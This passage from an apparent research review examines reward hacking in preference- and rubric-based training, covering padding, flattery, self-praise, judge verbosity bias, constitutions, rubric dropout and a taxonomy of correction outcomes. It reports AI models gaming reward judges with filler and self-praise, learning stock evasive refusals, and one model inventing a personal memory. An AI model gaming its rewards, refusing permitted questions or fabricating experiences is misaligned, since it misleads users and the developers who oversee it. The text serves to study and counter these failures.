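| Starting chat model as judge | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON with the added rules | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The rules greatly improved accuracy on the comparisons with added praise but lowered it by about two points on the original comparisons. Accuracy without the rules was 17.3%, far below chance, so the praise must have been attached mainly to the worse answers. That also explains why accuracy with the rules is higher on these comparisons than on the original ones. A reward model that ignored the praise would stay near 70%, whereas this one penalizes it and so has an extra clue to which answer is worse.

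In the first three rows, the reward model trained on human preferences was much harder to fool than the chat model. SALMON learned its principles from the chat model's judgments, and it appears to have learned the chat model's weakness from them too.

Sun and colleagues call the rules "markedly effective", but they do not report how often the trained policy praised itself, gave vague advice or taught too much, with or without the rules. They tested the reward model on one fixed piece of praise, but a policy in training could produce subtler forms, such as a claim that its method covers every case. They left human evaluation to later work. The policy's MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 over the whole reinforcement learning stage, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone.

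The same training run also rewarded length directly. Sun and colleagues considered their judge too weak to recognise the more helpful answer reliably, and they observed that users and strong chat models tend to prefer longer answers. They therefore added 5 × tokens / 1,024 to the reward for general questions and subtracted 2 × tokens / 1,024 for reasoning questions. Counting each word as a token, the 54 extra words in the padded egg answer would add 0.26 to its reward.

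In the published samples, the chat model's answers gained both better content and padding after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model answered a question about remainders wrongly. Afterwards it got the right answer, then restated the whole solution in a closing summary. Its explanation of two ideas in quantum physics grew from two paragraphs to a list of four points plus a summary, and one of the points covered applications the user hadn't requested. Sun and colleagues picked these samples by hand, so the samples don't show how common the padding was.

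### Specific and general principles

SALMON's rules are narrow and respond to known exploits, while a broad principle might cover exploits that nobody has noticed yet. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. One reward model learned from four principles written for each trait, and another from a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

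The general version was slightly worse at detecting the traits. Crowdworkers still judged the policy trained on it to be almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms, and the policy stated fewer problematic desires. Only the largest models generalised this well. Kundu and colleagues conclude that general principles can replace part of a long list, but that detailed ones give finer control.

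Kundu and colleagues name sycophancy as one of the problems that motivated the work, but neither sycophancy nor padding was among the five traits. Controlling length depends on fine detail, which favours specific rules. An instruction to do what is best for humanity doesn't tell a judge model whether a 17-word answer is better than a 71-word one, so the choice depends on the model's own preferences. They acknowledge this weakness in general terms, noting that a short constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque model.

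#### Testing principles one at a time

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou et al., 2025) measured how well 185 individual principles predict human choices. For each principle, Llama 3 8B chose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, ranging from 51.1% for the worst principle to 62.5% for the best. On helpfulness conversations, an instruction to choose "the better answer" reached 68.5%, more than any detailed principle.

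Positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones. If a negative principle matched people's choices 55% of the time, a positive one with 27% higher odds would match them only about 61% of the time.

Kyrychenko and colleagues found a different pattern when they fine-tuned a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had a judge compare its answers with the starting model's under each principle. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negatively worded, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positively worded. They suggest that concrete prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals.

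Subject matter could explain the result equally well. The training conversations were about harm, and most of the successful principles are about being cautious or culturally sensitive. The principle with the lowest win rate, 23.3%, was negative. The average win rate was 45.5%, so according to this judge, the model followed its constitution slightly less well after training than before. It won 25.7% of comparisons on friendliness, although one of the 58 principles is to give a friendly answer. None of these tests measured padding or flattery directly.

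#### Published constitutions

Companies also publish documents of this kind. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid sycophancy and flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" by February 2025, and it called for thorough but efficient answers. Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. A written rule limits an exploit only if the reward for following the rule outweighs the other signals that favour the exploit.

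OpenAI moved towards general principles in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* retired much of the detailed style guidance and organised the document around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Based on Kundu and colleagues' results, a capable model may generalise well from such values but give developers somewhat less control over details such as length.

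A constitution can also serve as training text rather than as instructions for a judge. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on alignment tests that looked nothing like those documents. It also reports that training on dilemmas similar to one test improved results on that test but not on held-out measures.

### What preference labels already imply

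Researchers can also derive a constitution from existing preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. A model first proposes principles that might explain individual comparisons. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices, and discards those that do badly.

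"Choose the longer answer" would be a strong candidate for a principle. Its agreement with a dataset is the share of comparisons that the longer answer won, which was about 58% in the HH-RLHF comparisons that Zhao and colleagues used. In C3AI, the average principle matched 57.8% of human choices on a mixture that included HH-RLHF. The datasets and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a rule about length seems to predict people's choices about as well as a small model applying a typical principle about ethics or helpfulness.

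High agreement does not show that annotators followed the rule. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) illustrates this with a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only that choice might infer a principle in favour of detail. But the annotator's written reason was about tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive.

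Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from annotators' reasons for their choices, supplemented by general statements of what people want from AI. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one derived from choices alone, but models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks.

Reasons do not always protect against padding, however. In another of their examples, a user asks for an in-depth explanation of a topic without naming one. Both answers ask for the topic, but the longer one also lists what the explanation will include, such as simple language and a closing summary. The annotator called the longer answer slightly better because it offered a more detailed plan, and the method turned this reason into a principle that responses should have "a clear and detailed plan or outline". A judge applying that principle would reward a long plan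 for an explanation even if the response explained nothing.

### The judge's taste for length

An AI judge has its own biases, whatever the constitution contains. One is verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which invented references swayed both AI judges and people.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which four judges compared summaries of 200 articles written by four models, in both orders, and chose the better one overall. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This is an association, and a longer summary may deserve to win because it covers more of the article, so the figure is an upper limit on how often length alone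 could have decided the choice.

Differences between judges are clearer in tests that control the content. *Judging the Judges* used some pairs in which one answer had added filler and others in which one answer had material removed. The Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers whatever the content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded completeness, as a judge must do to apply a principle against padding. The choice of judge may therefore matter as much as the wording of the principle.

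An invented example shows why a rule has to be strong enough to offset its judge's bias. Suppose that without a rule the judge's log-odds in favour of the padded egg answer are 0.405, and a principle against unnecessary words lowers them by 0.3. The remaining log-odds of 0.105 mean that the judge picks the padded answer only 53% of the time. But with β = 0.1, a policy that padded half its answers before training would still pad 74% of them afterwards, compared with 98% without the rule.

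### Whether prohibitions are harder to exploit

SALMON's successful rule was a prohibition, and C3AI's model did best on principles about what to avoid. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, offers a possible explanation in three steps.

The argument for writing principles as prohibitions begins with the claim that nobody can fully specify what makes one answer better than another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on what the reader knows. A choice between two answers loses most of this information, and a model can learn the surface features that remain, such as agreement with the user. The second claim is that a judge can check for each kind of error, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a broken format, separately and without knowing all of the reader's preferences. Finally, each prohibition permanently rules out some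 answers, so after enough of them almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

Cheng cites Constitutional AI as support, arguing that its constitution is mainly negative. That description fits the critiques in the first step of Bai and colleagues' method, nearly all of which concern harm, but not the principles that produce the reward. Under all 16 of those principles, the judge chooses which of two answers is better on some scale, and the reward model then learns from those choices in the same way as from human preferences. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, but in their tests all the assistants were sycophantic, including Claude.

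The second step works for some tone exploits. Agreeing that soaked beans can go straight into the slow cooker is a factual error, and a judge that knows the facts can reject it whoever is asking. Padding and flattery are harder to prohibit. The advice about altitude is padding for someone at sea level but essential for someone in the mountains, and whether praise for a poem is flattery depends on the poem. Applying "don't pad" and "don't flatter" therefore requires the same judgments about the reader and the content that make positive preferences hard to specify. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, and would leave them to preference learning. This means the theory doesn't cover much of the length and tone behavior that written principles are meant to correct.

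Even a long list of prohibitions can permit unacceptable answers. An assistant that always answers "I don't know" breaks no rule against harm, padding or flattery. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in their earlier models. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the models learned to refuse sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", sometimes for the rest of the conversation. To counter this, the researchers gave crowdworkers in their new comparison tests a positive instruction, to prefer answers that engage with the question and explain any objection.

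Cheng's strongest experimental support comes from mathematics, where training that only penalises wrong solutions has matched methods that also reward right ones. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but a model has to judge whether an answer breaks a rule about padding or flattery. The policy can exploit that model's mistakes whether the rule says what to do or what to avoid.

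## Rubrics that forbid padding and self-praise

With a written principle, the AI judge decides one broad question about each pair of answers. A rubric replaces that question with a list of narrower ones, such as whether an answer gives a boiling time or opens with a compliment, and the reward is the weighted total of the verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each prompt to train models on medical and scientific questions, where no program can check the answer. Narrow questions are easier to judge, but the reward doesn't penalize faults that no criterion covers.

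### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should have, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. Ignoring the signs when adding up weights,

reward = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria not met) / total weight

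The invented rubric below scores three answers to the egg question: the plain answer, the padded one, and the padded one without its opening sentence of praise.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain, 17 words | Padded, 71 words | Padded without praise, 56 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a boiling time of ten to twelve minutes | 5 | met | met | met |
| Says to cool the egg in cold water | 3 | met | met | met |
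| Introduces the topic | 1 | not met | met | met |
| Tells the reader what result to expect | 1 | not met | met | met |
| Reward from these four | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Praises the user or the question | −3 | not met | met | not met |
| Reward from all five | | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The first four criteria all reward the presence of something, and filler is enough to meet the third and fourth. The negative criterion puts the plain answer ahead of the padded one only because its penalty is larger than the 2 points the padding earns. With a weight of −1, the padded answer would still win, 0.91 to 0.82. The third answer gets full marks with 39 more words than the plain one, so training on this rubric would remove the compliment and keep the rest of the padding.

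Awarding 3 points for "does not praise the user or the question" would give exactly the same rewards. The important factor is the share of the total weight that depends on avoiding faults, however the criterion is worded.

### Rules against praise and self-justification

Moonshot AI used rubrics to train its chat model Kimi K2 on open-ended prompts. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its own answers by comparing them in pairs under several rubrics, instead of adding up weighted verdicts. Of the three core rubrics that describe a good answer, one covers brevity and another covers a neutral tone without unwarranted flattery.

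Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. It may still describe its content, so "These steps cover boiling and cooling" would pass but "This gives you everything you need" would not. Developers can make a rubric mandatory, but the model keeps some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its own preferences. Answers that exceed a token budget, which depends on the type of task, receive a separate penalty.

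An appendix to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* warns that this scheme may favour answers that sound confident and assertive, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the rules, which exclude disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and to the clarity rubric, which rewards a single definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Neither of the two published rules mentions hedging, so the judge may have applied them more broadly than their wording requires.

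Reward models often favour confident-sounding answers already, and a ban on hedging would strengthen that preference. It could also penalise necessary hedges, such as the one in the reply about the mole. The rules may therefore have replaced flattery with false confidence, but the appendix doesn't measure this side effect or how often K2 praised users with and without the rules.

In early training runs for *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), the policy quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving its answers. The researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring exploits and wrote a rubric against them for later stages, much as the SALMON researchers added rules during training. Under this rubric, an answer that praises the question in its first sentence, or praises itself anywhere, scores zero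 whatever its other merits.

A veto removes the need to choose a weight. The padded egg answer would fall from 1.00 to 0, no matter how many points its padding earned. But the 56-word version would still score 1.00, and so would a version that moved the compliment to its second sentence. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" would also be allowed under the published instructions, because it praises the subject rather than the question.

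Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for this. Their final model, based on Qwen3 30B, gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, most of them tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. That gain reflects the whole training programme, so we can't tell from it how much the veto contributed.

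One of their published samples shows that a style rubric can fail to penalize fabrication. The prompt asked the model when in its life it had felt most alive. The original model replied that it doesn't experience personal moments as humans do, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own memory. The accompanying rubric rewards concrete physical detail and an authentic voice, and it ranks stylistic authenticity above "technical correctness". None of its criteria covers whether the story is true, and the veto on praise wouldn't apply to the invention. A single sample can't show how common this was.

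*AMARIS* (2026) automates the search for new exploits. During training, a language model checks individual answers for signs such as keyword stuffing, sycophancy and length gaming, then decides whether the rubric needs changing. This shortens the time between an exploit appearing and the rubric addressing it, but only if the model detects the exploit.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

A sound rubric can still fail if the judge applies it badly. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong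 judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

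By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved, according to the panel. This figure covers only new credit, not the total reward. Credit that the judge withdraws and later restores also counts as new, which adds some random error to the measure.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the finding. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

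The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treating an implied point as stated, and accepting a related point in place of the specific one required. For example, if an egg rubric asked for cold water and the reason for using it, a judge making the first mistake might give full credit to an answer that mentions only the water. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one seventh as many, so better judging greatly reduced this exploit without eliminating it.

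### Points for saying more

With the strong judge, the policy still learned to write too much. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong judge's medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

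| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. At 8.6% of the total, the rule against praise in the egg example would have a weight of about 0.94, too little to offset the 2 points gained by padding.

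During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rise was largest for safety disclaimers (from 25.6% to 60.4%), which a stock sentence can supply. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer, even among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. But the researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the extra length.

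The 78.4% figure probably overstates how much neutral judges would prefer the original model. The instructions for judging without a rubric include a conciseness rating and require the judge to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the original model's style. The lower ratings for factual correctness are harder to explain this way.

On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but neither training nor these ratings used those rubrics. A more likely reason is that answers grew less on these prompts, to 1.7 times their original length.

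*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has language models write rubrics for sections of scientific papers. Its instructions to the models require each rubric to penalise padded writing, and give a rubric that "keeps rewarding fluent over-inclusion" as an example of systematic failure.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has several biases at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell when an exploit begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant a known bias:

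reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score without the bonus measures quality. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, planting one of four features in each run. The table gives the step at which hacking began, when the bonus had become a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

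| Planted preference | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | no hacking | 68 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Self-praise took longest to appear. In the first 60 steps, successful answers were less likely to contain it than unsuccessful ones, so training on the rubric score initially discouraged it. Features that often accompanied good answers spread sooner because training reinforced them along with the content. A developer who stopped a trial run at step 400 would have concluded that the judge's bias toward self-praise was harmless. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two settings without hacking might also have shown hacking with longer training.

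Once self-praise began, it did large damage. On IFBench, the policy trained on instruction following with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before any training. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. But the exploit looked like an improvement on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers. There, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

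The experiment doesn't measure how strongly real judges favour self-praise, since the researchers chose the size of the bonus. They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Hacking tended to start sooner with larger bonuses, but features that rarely accompanied good answers still took longer to spread.

#### Finding the start of an exploit

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching training logs. It reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears, and searches more closely around the point where it becomes common.

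Across the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run, where the true starting point was uncertain by 142 steps, accounted for 82 of these. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning at fixed intervals raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Because this test included only runs with hacking, it didn't measure the rate of false alarms. The agent doesn't correct the hacking it finds, so a developer still has to change the rubric or the judge.

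### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change the reward without adding any rules. At each training step, they ignore a random share of the rubric's criteria but always keep at least three. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A stock phrase or template that satisfies one criterion then earns points for it only on some steps.

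They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to new questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

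| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. In longer runs of two full passes through the data, the models trained with dropout still scored higher.

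The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. Yang and colleagues trained nearly every setting only once, but they trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. The second run averaged 23.1%, below the 23.2% without dropout, so it did not reproduce the 3-point gain in the table. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes, by as much as 7 points.

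Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout leaves each answer's average advantage unchanged except for a constant factor. Padding that is rewarded under the full rubric is therefore still rewarded on average. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, though they offer this only as an intuition.

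Randomly dropping rubric criteria can remove the rules against padding on some training steps. One medical rubric concerns the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of its 16 criteria ask for a brief, focused answer. Others require two names for the condition to appear at least twice each, a separate section on the upper age limit, and a numbered list of anatomical factors. When half the criteria are dropped, both brevity criteria disappear about a quarter of the time, and no remaining criterion discourages padding on those steps.

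A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. It raised the 8B model's score by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. But it also treats the two brevity criteria as one block, so both would be dropped about half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Exempting such criteria from dropout would avoid this, and Yang and colleagues list it as a variant they have not tried.

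## Removal, substitution and overcorrection defined

Kimi K2's rules against flattery may have encouraged false confidence, and several length penalties may have removed useful detail along with the padding. Judging a correction therefore requires checking what else changed, as well as whether the targeted exploit became rarer. Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes by what happens to the trained policy, regardless of how the correction works.

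### Two measurements on the trained policy

The definitions compare two policies trained from the same starting model with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The first measurement is the change in average true quality. The second is the change in the average level of each untargeted feature that doesn't itself contribute to quality, such as unfounded confidence when the correction targets length.

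| True quality | Untargeted features unchanged | At least one untargeted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Removal | Improvement with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Suppose a cooking assistant trained without a length penalty gives correct and complete instructions 80% of the time and promises a guaranteed result 30% of the time. If a length penalty raises the rate of correct and complete instructions to 85% and leaves the rate of promises at 30%, the outcome is removal. If the penalty produces the same improvement but promises rise to 45%, the outcome is an improvement with a side effect, which Lamparth and colleagues call "contaminated success". If correct and complete instructions fall to 74%, the outcome is harmful substitution when promises rise and overcorrection when they stay at 30%.

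The table doesn't include the targeted feature, so a correction that only halves the reward for length can count as removal if quality rises and nothing else changes, even though the policy still pads its answers. To know whether the exploit is gone, a developer also has to measure length.

Lamparth and colleagues propose a test to distinguish two possible causes of overcorrection. The developer applies the correction at several partial strengths and trains a policy at each. If some partial strength gives better quality than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the targeted feature carried useful information. The fixed penalty per word on the egg and bean answers showed both cases. A slightly smaller penalty ranked both pairs correctly, but no penalty of any size did once the safe bean answer needed 120 words.

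### Why audit scores cannot certify removal

The argument against relying on audit data has four premises:

1. Reward models respond to several superficial features at once. Besides length, confidence and agreement, the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues collect includes rewards for redundant spaces and invented supporting details.
2. These features are correlated. Language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, for example, which makes some long answers less confident. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were more sycophantic and also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877.
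3. Developers fit and check corrections on audit data.
4. Training moves the policy towards answers that differ from the audit data, and the direction depends on how features go together in the starting model's answers.

The third premise makes some checks nearly uninformative. In the standard correction that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, a developer uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature contributes to the reward on the audit data, then subtracts the targeted feature's contribution. Repeating the regression on the same data must give a coefficient of zero for that feature and unchanged coefficients for the others, so the correction passes this check whatever policy it later produces.

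Their first theorem extends the point to every score that depends only on audit data, including accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. It shows that, with the reward model, the correction, the audit data, β and the definition of true quality all fixed, four different starting models can lead to removal, improvement with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every audit score is identical in the four cases, and adding test pairs or features, or knowing the true quality of every audit answer, doesn't help tell them apart.

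By the second theorem, the average true quality and the average level of every relevant feature under both trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. This is close to true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes, but it specifies what developers need to measure. For instance, a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval is computed from the policy's own answers, but it estimates the change in quality and not the changes in untargeted features, so it can't distinguish removal from improvement with a side effect.

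Scores based only on rankings also don't measure changes in the scale of the reward. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the ranking of answers stays the same, but KL-penalised training behaves as if β had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after a correction.

Audit scores can still be useful predictors despite the first theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and others trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the results of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. The experiment used other reward models as a proxy for true quality. An audit score can help a developer choose which corrections to try, but the developer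 still has to test the resulting policy.

### A worked example with three features

The proof of the first theorem uses an example small enough to calculate by hand. Three numbers describe each answer, and we can think of them as length (y1), confident tone (y2) and true quality (y3). The reward model adds them up:

reward = y1 + y2 + y3

The correction removes y1. In the starting model's answers, each number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between length and confidence is Σ12, the correlation between length and quality is Σ13, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

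At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With normal distributions and a reward that is a weighted sum, this leaves the spread and the correlations as they were. It moves each feature's average by the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β:

| Average under the trained policy | Original reward | Corrected reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
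| Confidence, y2 | (1 + Σ12)/β | 1/β | −Σ12/β |
| Quality, y3 | (1 + Σ13)/β | 1/β | −Σ13/β |

Four starting models now give the four outcomes. The numbers below use β = 1.

| Σ12 | Σ13 | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
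| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit data, a set of answers in which the three features are uncorrelated. On pairs of these answers, the original reward ranks the better answer higher about 70% of the time, and the corrected reward 75%. A developer would see the same five-point improvement in all four cases, although quality falls in two of them.

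The corrected policies also have the same average confidence and quality in every row. The outcomes differ because uncorrected training would have produced different policies across the rows. Where Σ13 is positive, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had also been raising quality. Removing the length term removes that gain, even though length adds nothing to quality once y3 is known. Where Σ13 is negative, rewarding length had been lowering quality.

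If both correlations are zero, the correction lowers length without changing confidence or quality, which counts as no effect. If only Σ13 is zero, the result is neutral substitution.

#### When the audit data decides the outcome

In this example, the choice of audit data doesn't affect the correction, because a regression recovers the same three coefficients from any sufficiently varied set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues show that the choice does matter when the reward is a nonlinear function of length. They add y1² to the reward, so that extra length lowers the reward for very short answers and raises it for longer ones.

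They then fit the correction on two sets of audit answers, using the same starting model and β = 4 for both. When fitted on answers of average length, the regression gives length a coefficient of 1.0. Subtracting that term lowers quality by 0.10 and confidence by 0.15, which is a harmful substitution. When fitted on much shorter answers, the coefficient is about −1.4, so the correction adds a bonus for length. Quality then rises by 0.14 and confidence by 0.21, which is an improvement with a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend fitting a correction on at least two sets of audit data, for example one labelled by people and one by an AI judge, and comparing the resulting policies.

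### What "shift" can mean

Lamparth and colleagues write that a correction "redirects" optimisation pressure onto other features, and their conference abstract uses the verb "rotate". Their definition requires only that a second feature change, although both verbs suggest that the second exploit grows when the first shrinks. In the worked example, average confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0 wherever Σ12 is 0.5. The taxonomy counts this as redirection, even though a developer who penalised length would probably welcome a drop in false confidence too.

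The second exploit grows only if Σ12 is negative. With Σ12 = −0.5, average confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the reward for each unit of confidence is unchanged. Confidence rises because rewarding length also encouraged the hedges that came with longer answers, and that reward has been removed. Premise 2 makes this case plausible for real models, and the change is in the same direction as the one Lamparth and colleagues report from their training runs with a length penalty.

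The first theorem still holds under a stricter definition that counts only growth. Changing Σ12 from 0.5 to −0.5 in the two middle rows makes confidence rise by 0.5 in both and does not alter the changes in quality. The audit scores are still identical. A report on a correction should still give the direction of each change, because the label alone doesn't show whether the second exploit grew or shrank.

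#### A fixed distance from the starting model

Pressure behaves more like a fixed quantity when training stops at a set KL divergence instead of using a set β. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Let the three features be independent with variance 1. Moving their averages from zero to m1, m2 and m3 then costs a KL divergence of

(m1² + m2² + m3²) / 2

With a total budget K and three equal reward terms, the best policy moves each average by √(2K/3). After the correction removes the length term, the same budget covers two features, and each moves by √(2K/2). The shifts in confidence and quality therefore both grow by a factor of √(3/2), or about 22%, even though confidence has no correlation with length. The correction improves quality, with increased confidence as a side effect. With β fixed, it would have had no effect on either feature.

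Best-of-N selection gives the same ratio because it uses only the ranking of answers. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. Selecting on three equal terms therefore raises each feature by 1.77/√3, or 1.02, and selecting on two raises each by 1.77/√2, or 1.25.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as the original form of GRPO does, also enlarges the remaining terms. Removing one of the three terms lowers the reward's standard deviation from √3 to √2, so each remaining term counts for 22% more. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of their correction that restores the reward's original spread, which here multiplies the remaining terms by the same factor. They argue that this version separates changes in the mix of features from changes in scale. In this example, however, the rescaling alone changes the label from "no effect" to "improvement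 with a side effect".

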